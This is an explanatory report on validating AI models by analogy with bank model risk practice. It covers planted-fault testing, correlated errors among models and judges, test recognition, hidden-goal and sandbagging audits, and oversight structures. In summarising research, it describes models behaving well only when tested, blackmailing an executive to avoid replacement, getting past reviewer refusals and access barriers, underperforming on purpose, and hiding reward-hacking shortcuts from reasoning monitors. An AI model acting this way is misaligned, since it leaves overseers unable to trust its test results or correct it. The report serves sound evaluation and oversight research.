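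A bank could test its human reviewers by planting faults for them to find, and it can test a challenger the same way. If the challenger catches 45 out of 50 planted faults, its estimated catch rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of about 78 to 97 percent. If it also flags nine real faults, there are probably about ten in total. That total is reliable only if real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones. Real faults may be harder to find, because testers can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and subtle sabotage is harder to imitate than a wrong number in a table.

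Tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic problems, supply real ground truth but cover only a small part of what people ask AI systems to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, which makes real behaviour difficult to predict from test results. A correct answer is also weak evidence of how the system reached it, since an agent can pass a program's tests by rewriting them. Even marking can be ambiguous. In the borrower experiment, some replies began with "high risk" and then gave a corrected verdict, so one wording had a substantial error rate if the researchers marked the first verdict and no errors if they marked the whole reply.

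Without an answer key, the easiest check is to see where the champion and challenger disagree. This works on real cases that nobody has marked, but it doesn't show which model is wrong, and it can't detect a mistake that both models make.

Contradictions can reveal some of those shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and we can establish this without knowing which statement is true. In tests of 15 models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 11 percent were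 false.

The gap between those figures comes from models that accept the false statement and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so this check can't distinguish them from correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues found that systems trained for consistency on such pairs rarely contradict themselves, which makes the check least useful for the systems a developer would most like to use. The check would also miss a model that told the same lie every time.

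### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure?

The formula for repeated runs of a bank's agent, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also gives the highest overall failure rate compatible with n clean, independent tests at 95 percent confidence. For a large n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

The table applies this to a service with ten million uses a day, which is small by the standards of the largest chatbots.

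| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

A single failure during testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

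Comparing two versions takes even more tests. If the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one twice, the tester needs about 235,000 tests of each version, by the sample-size formula for a live split, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The tester would expect roughly 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. With only 10,000 tests of each, a result of one failure against two would not show that the new version fails more often.

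These numbers hold only if the grader notices every failure. If it catches only half of them, 30,000 tests with no failure flagged rule out a true failure rate above 2 in 10,000, not above 1 in 10,000. If the model hides one kind of failure so well that the grader never notices it, even a billion clean tests put no limit on how often it happens.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of an unusual kind on which the model fails one time in ten, and the model never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. A tester who uses only ordinary requests could run 30,000 clean tests and report a rate below 1 in 10,000, while a service handling 10 million requests a day would produce 10,000 failures daily.

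A tester who knows which requests can cause failures needs far fewer tests. If every failure comes from that unusual 1 percent of requests, 300 tests on them without a failure are enough to bound the overall failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Insurers do something similar when they test the parts of a catastrophe model instead of waiting for the catastrophe. This approach depends on knowing that no failures happen elsewhere, which is rarely possible with a system that people can ask anything.

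Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates required of software that lives depend on. They argued that running several separately written programs together doesn't solve this, because no feasible experiment could show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

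### Two models with the same blind spot

A challenger's value depends on how often it is right when the champion is wrong. If both models answer yes-or-no questions, and their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. The table shows what happens when each model is wrong on 5 percent of cases.

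| Correlation | Both models wrong | Champion's errors exposed by disagreement | Cases on which the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% | 95.3% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 24% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong on the same case about ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and the challenger exposes only half as many of the champion's errors. The models also agree more often, so a developer who judged the arrangement by its agreement rate would think it had improved. Bank validators know this danger from benchmarks that use the same data as the model being checked.

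When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which draws attention to the case. So it also matters whether they choose the same wrong answer.

### Independently written programs

The classic evidence about shared errors comes from ordinary software. Engineers had proposed "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority's answer. The safety calculation usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

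Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 0.97 percent of the time. That rate is poor for a missile defence system, but a program with that rate can still pass 200 tests, which rule out only rates above 1.5 percent.

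If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They failed together on 1,255, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, several programmers used the angle between them, which could be 180 degrees or zero, but some forgot one of the two values. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so separating the programmers was not enough to prevent them.

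Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Their result showed that a safety calculation based on independence can be far too optimistic. They had already said in the original paper that it did not show that the method never works.

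### How similar are language models' errors?

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set with more choices, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models from different companies also made similar ones.

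Goel and colleagues reached a similar result by measuring how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they do so on 91 percent instead, which is halfway from 82 to 100, the simplest version of the measure gives a similarity of 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

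In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern when they asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

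k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges like them would bring the total above 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9 percent of these. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Even the average correlation between pairs can make a group of models look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a large test failed on the same 5.2 percent of its mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The exact ratio is uncertain because that 5.2 percent was only 17 problems, but a developer who looked only at pairs would have underestimated how often all the models failed together.

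Models share errors in other kinds of work too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. When 15 small models made rough numerical estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme cases.

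Errors in the answer key may explain some of the apparent rise in similarity between models as accuracy increases. When the key has a wrong answer, every good model will be marked wrong on that question. Suppose 3 percent of a key's answers are wrong, and two models each make real mistakes on another 5 percent of questions, independently of each other. Each model appears to be wrong 8 percent of the time, and their errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.35. Faulty keys matter most for the best models, because they make few real mistakes.

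Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain all of the models' shared errors. In the estimation study, removing the 5.5 percent of questions that looked suspect changed the shared errors by only about 5 percent. Hossain and colleagues changed up to a tenth of the labels at random, which barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. That result is less reassuring about the three leading models, because their real errors are much rarer.

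### Judges that favour their own work

A judge with the same blind spots as the model it is judging will tend to overrate it. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Excluding a model from judging itself is therefore not enough to make the contest fair.

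This can happen without anything like loyalty. Suppose a judge would get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and marks an answer right if it matches its own. A weaker model gets 20 wrong, including those 10, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 6 of the 10. The judge gives it 86 points instead of 80. A stronger model gets only 5 wrong, all among the judge's 10, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 3 of them. It loses 5 points for correct answers that the judge marks wrong and gains 3 for wrong answers that the judge marks right, so it gets 93 instead of 95. The judge's scores put the two models 7 points apart, when the true gap is 15.

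Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Those used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer that used its current champion to judge possible replacements could therefore reject a real improvement.

Models also favour their own work over people's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that lets a model choose between its own draft and an employee's may end up with the worse one, and it won't be able to tell from the model's verdict.

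### When an imperfect challenger still helps

A challenger can still be useful. If two models are each wrong on 5 percent of 10,000 cases, with an error correlation of 0.5, the champion makes 500 errors and the models disagree 475 times. If people investigate every disagreement and can work out which model was right, they will find about 238 of the champion's errors. If they checked 475 cases at random, they would find about 24. The challenger helps them find ten times as many errors with the same number of checks, even though they still miss more than half.

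Those missed errors are among the 9,525 cases on which the models agree, so people should examine some of these too. A random sample of 500 would contain about 14 shared errors, from which the developer could estimate a total of roughly 260, with a range of about 130 to 400. This sampling serves the same purpose as a lender's random approvals.

People have to settle the disagreements because other models do it badly. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but counting votes often failed to pick it out. Chen tried to train software to predict which model would be right on each question, but it achieved almost none of the possible gain.

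Referring every disagreement to people can also be expensive. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on less than a third of the items, so people would have had to review more than two-thirds of the items if every split verdict had been referred to them.

The evidence for the usual advice, to choose a challenger from a different developer, is weaker than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about as correlated between developers (0.42 on average) as within one developer (0.40). Chen found a small benefit on a mixed set of tests, with correlations of 0.46 between model families and 0.53 within them. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9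 percent. With a different kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

Much weaker models make different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small one with downloadable weights was only 0.07. But the small models were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the leading ones. Applying the formula above to a typical pair with those averages gives the following comparison.

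| Challenger to a leading model | Champion's errors exposed | Cases people must review |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's leading model | 52% | 11% |
| A small open-weight model | 57% | 35% |

The small model exposes slightly more errors, but people have to review three times as many cases, most of them false alarms. It might be worth using where an undetected error would be very harmful.

Changing the method of checking is promising, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave small models specialised instructions, each for a narrow part of checking a proof, and in several cases they became about as accurate as leading models. The small models made fewer errors, but they may not have made different ones. Rewording the request may do little. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, giving judges different styles of prompt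 did not make their errors less correlated. A larger change of method, such as having a program count the invoices an agent opened, removes the need for a second model's opinion on that point.

The best-supported approach is to choose candidates by measuring how their errors overlap, rather than by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for a measured difference in how they produce answers gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The reductions were modest. On one benchmark, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. On the hardest benchmark, the chosen groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer, which is worthwhile if a person can take over those questions.

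Measuring the overlap requires some cases with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to flag probable shared errors among claims that both models accepted. The detector had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only about 0.65 on new ones, so it could help people decide which agreements to examine first, but not which to trust.

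Nearly all of this evidence concerns honest mistakes on questions with known answers. Deception could be harder to catch, because a model that could predict what its challenger would miss might misbehave only in those cases. The challenger's catch rate on honest mistakes would then be weak evidence of how often it catches deliberate ones.

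## What changes when the model can tell it is being tested?

A good test result becomes weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Researchers know more about how often models recognise tests than about whether recognising one changes how they behave.

Validators in finance assume that a model will behave the same way in use as in their tests. Bank staff may game a test, but a credit scorecard receives only the applicant's details, so it can't distinguish a validator's file from a real application.

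A language model receives much more. The text of a test may contain clues, such as a company that doesn't exist, a password left in an unlikely place, or a question laid out like those in published exams. The model's training data may also include a lot of writing about how people test AI systems. Training makes a model good at telling one kind of text from another, so it can learn to detect tests without anyone designing it to.

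Benchmarks made of published questions are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. In many pre-release tests, developers invent a scenario that tempts the model to misbehave, and the temptation can look too convenient. A shadow run uses real cases, so it is probably harder to recognise when the model is a chatbot writing a single reply. But when the model is an agent, the tester has to simulate the result of each action, and the model may notice that the results are simulated.

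Comparisons between two models can also be distorted if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose a champion and a challenger both misbehave on 2 percent of the tasks they take to be real, and never on tasks they recognise as tests. If the champion recognises 10 percent of tests and the challenger 50 percent, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 1.8 and 1.0 percent. The developer would promote the challenger for its lower rate, even though the difference comes entirely from its recognising more tests.

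A model has to recognise nearly every test to hide a fault of this size. The table shows how many tests a developer would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate in testing | Tests needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 150 |
| 50% | 1% | 300 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 750 |
| 99% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

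### How often do models recognise a test?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents than on chats.

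Those models were asked directly whether they were being tested. A model that can answer that question may never consider it unprompted, but some do. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests for misbehaviour and often understood their exact purpose. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes told its testers it thought they were testing it.

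Larger models seem to be better at recognizing that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that recognition rose with size along a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied the measure by the same factor. The largest Llama model in the study had 70 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the leading systems.

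How often OpenAI's models show awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 43 percent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 percent, according to the news site Forkast. For GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, the figure was 41.1 percent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports much lower rates from a replay of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 percent.

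Both sets of figures rise roughly threefold from Sol to Astra, but Apollo's are four to six times as high as OpenAI's. This gap is plausible because OpenAI was replaying real work. A statement such as "this model recognises 10 percent of tests" therefore means little without knowing which tests were used.

Models also mistake real work for a test. In the original coding sessions, which were real work by a mix of models, 0.76 percent showed signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, which could cause real damage.

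OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He is right if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but if recognising a test doesn't change its behaviour, similar scores mean similar behaviour.

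Most of these figures for leading models count only what a model writes. When GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests less often than GPT-5.5, it may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned fewer of those it recognised. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests without saying so. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests had internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, including some in which it wrote nothing about it.

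### Does recognition change behaviour?

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, such as how a grader will mark its answer. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A second model sorts the cases by reading the first model's reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

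*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

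The gap is striking, but the model's own suspicion determined which group each run fell into. Perhaps the model reasoned more carefully in some runs, which led to both more suspicion and better behaviour. A lender comparing two models would have the same problem if applicants chose which model scored them.

OpenAI's replay gives a rough check on how much recognising a test matters in ordinary coding work. Astra drew 53 percent fewer serious warnings than Sol. Suppose that neither model ever misbehaves on a task it recognises as a test. If the models recognised only the tests they mentioned, Astra's extra awareness would reduce its warnings by just 7 percent. Explaining the whole difference would require Astra to have recognised about 55 percent of the tasks, nearly all of them silently. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about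 57 percent fewer warnings. So the awareness Astra expressed can't explain the improvement, though silent recognition could account for part of it.

Better experiments keep the task the same and change only whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with this recognition, strengthen or suppress it, and rerun the test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this with open-weight reasoning models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. Changing the models' awareness changed how readily they complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A model might comply more often in a test because it expects no real consequences, in which case the test would overstate how often it complies in real use.

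Anthropic ran a similar check before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed some of the patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often. This is good evidence that recognising tests was improving some of the model's results. It is not conclusive, because suppressing a pattern may also disturb something else, such as the model's general caution.

### Training against the test

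Bank validators don't accept a model's good results on the data used to build it as evidence that it works. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own tests, suggesting that people can treat a test in which a model reasons about grading much like one the model saw in training.

A test can also mislead a developer who uses it to correct a model. Suppose a model lies in 20 test scenarios, and the developer trains it until it stops. The model may have stopped lying altogether, or only in situations like those 20. In either case, it will pass if the developer runs the same scenarios again.

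Google accidentally produced a case of this kind, which Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

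If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. Someone who monitored the run by counting the model's references to shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google also did a similar run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, and references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the fall.

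A bank that has used up its test data can wait for another year of loans. The developer's problem is harder because the training has damaged the method of measurement as well as the test data. New tasks would not help much if the overseer still looked for the same admissions in the model's reasoning. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers can create a weaker form of the problem without training on a test. Suppose a developer retrains a model after each failure and releases the first version that passes. The test catches 80 percent of faulty versions, but each round of retraining has only a 5 percent chance of fixing the fault. Of every 100 retrained versions, the 5 sound ones pass, and so do 19 of the 95 faulty ones. About four in five of the versions that pass still have the fault. If retraining worked half the time, the figure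 would be about one in six.

The simplest protection is to write new tests after training has finished. OpenAI did this for two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. In one, after an automatic reviewer refused an agent's command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get past it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Both tests avoid direct contamination, but a model may still recognise a test it has never seen. The tests will also lose some value if OpenAI uses the results to guide its next round of training.

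### Realistic tests and a look inside

Tests based on real use, such as OpenAI's replays, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. When OpenAI checked the realism of its simulation with Astra, the judge model picked the simulated session as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the ideal of 50 percent. OpenAI considers this a better guide to realism than the gap between 9.6 and 0.76 percent, because several models produced the original traffic.

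Ordinary work rarely gives an agent the chance to commit fraud or disable a safeguard, so a realistic sample of tasks contains few tests of whether it would do either. A developer can add such chances, but the more tempting they are, the more the task looks like a test.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results from probes trained on the layers, or successive stages, of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. At each model's best layer, the probe had an AUC above 0.7, so all six models represented some difference between tests and real use.

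An AUC of 0.7 is too low to sort individual prompts reliably. A probe may also respond to something simple, such as the layout of an exam question, that the model never treats as a sign of testing. Suppressing the pattern the probe detects and checking whether behaviour changes can help rule this out, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It argues that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

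A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only for the test. This worry is reasonable, but it could make every result count against the model, since misbehavior shows that it is unsafe and good behavior may hide a fault. A clean result is informative only if the developer knows how often its validators find a fault when there is one.

### Planting a fault for the validators to find

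*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers gave a model a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the goal.

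The teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why.

| Teams | What they could use | Found the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and training data, as well as conversations with it | 3 of 3 |
| One team | Conversations with the model only | 0 of 1 |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders. Like crosscoders, sparse autoencoders break internal activity into features, but they work on a single model.

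The failure of the one team restricted to conversations is weak evidence that conversations alone are not enough. If exactly one of four equally capable teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The exercise may also have been easier than a real audit for the other three teams, because the researchers had put documents describing the biases in the training data. If a model develops a bad goal by accident, its training data may contain no such documents.

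Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. The success rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

These rates affect how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal of this kind, and suppose the auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors with a 42 percent success rate find nothing, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the single agent, with its 13 percent success rate, finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. A clean result from auditors with a 90 percent success rate would lower it to about 1 percent.

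False alarms are also a problem. In a later exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell these from the honest models, even with access to the models' internals. Further training on correct examples brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it could also improve the honest ones, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

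The second exercise was harder in one respect, because some of its models had no planted faults. The four teams in Anthropic's first exercise could reasonably assume that something was wrong with the model and keep looking until they found it, but validators checking a real release don't know whether anything is wrong. A developer that wants to measure its validators should therefore give them a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, and count both the faults they miss and the sound models they reject.

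## Who could act as the independent validator of an AI developer?

Effective challenge requires a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get a model changed, and no candidate today has all three. A developer's own staff know its models best, but they work for the company that wants to sell those models. Outsiders have less to gain from a launch, but most see only what the developer shows them, and few can stop a release.

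| Candidate | What it can usually see | Main weakness | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal review team | Nearly everything, including unreleased models | Its employer profits from the launch | Varies; senior managers can often overrule it |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | It wants the developer to hire it again | None unless the developer grants it |
| Non-profit evaluator | Anything from ordinary use of the model to employee-like access | The developer can end the access | None, but it may publish criticism |
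| Government institute | Models that developers submit | Little time, and often no view of the training | None under a voluntary agreement |
| Customer such as a bank | The finished product and the supplier's documents | It sees too little to judge the model as a whole | Can refuse to buy, but can't stop other sales |

### Three lines of defence

Banks combine several kinds of reviewer in an arrangement called the three lines of defence. The first line is the business, such as a lending team that uses a credit model and has to manage its risks. The second is independent risk staff, usually including the model validators, who advise the business and challenge its work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

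In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI companies adopt the same structure. Managers of research projects and products would be responsible for the risks of their own work, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal auditors would check the whole system.

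The structure is common in other industries. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said their organisation used it, and the figure was 96 percent among financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did, but this does not show that risk actually fell.

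Critics object that people in the business may earn more by taking risks than by reducing them, and that risk staff may be too close to the business or lack the skill to challenge it. They also say that each group may relax because it expects the others to catch any problem, and that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them.

Adding reviewers does little to solve that last problem. Suppose risk staff and internal auditors each miss 20 percent of the serious faults in the material they review. If they search independently, only 4 percent of those faults go unnoticed by both. But if one serious fault in ten lies in material that the developers never hand over, nearly 14 percent of all serious faults go unnoticed. A third reviewer of the same quality, working independently from the same material, would lower this only to about 11 percent.

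*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a separate case for internal audit. Internal auditors examine how a company manages risk and don't need to retest every model. For example, after OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, internal auditors might have asked why the release process had no test for sycophancy and who could have acted on the expert testers' doubts. They would have taken the answers to the board, which otherwise depends on what managers tell it. Employees could also report concerns to the auditors.

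Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability. Capture is probably the most serious limit, because auditors who depend on managers for pay and promotion have a reason to be lenient with them. The board can reduce this danger by appointing the head of audit and setting that person's pay. The company would still need people to test its models.

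### What developers have promised

Some developers already have influential internal reviewers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied twelve developers' published policies for limiting severe risks from their models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the company's leaders could decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board could reverse the leaders' decision.

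Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or release certain models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't make clear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. This matters because someone who has approved a release is no longer an independent judge of it.

The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The table gives some of the results for independent checks.

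| Commitment | Highest score | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of AI risk | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven of the twelve scored zero |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | Anthropic scored 75%, for a review of procedures only |
| Outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | Both developers left it to their own discretion |
| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | 50% (Anthropic) | Discretionary |
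| Outsiders report without interference | 0% | No developer made the commitment |

Anthropic's external reviewers were to check whether the company had followed its own procedures, so a weak procedure that it followed perfectly would have passed. xAI committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards, but dropped the commitment in August.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Companies have also revised their policies since. While the researchers were finishing the study, Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development and explained its reasons at length. Outside reviewers have less influence if a developer hasn't said in advance which findings would make it stop.

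The zeros in the last row are the most worrying result. If a developer can edit or withhold an outside report, readers can't tell whether the reports they see are typical or just the favourable ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic tried a more open kind of review in October 2025, when it published a report concluding that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. METR and an internal team that had not written the report each reviewed it, and Anthropic published both reviews. METR agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. The reviews tested the reasoning well, but customers had been using Opus 4 since May, so neither review could have delayed its release.

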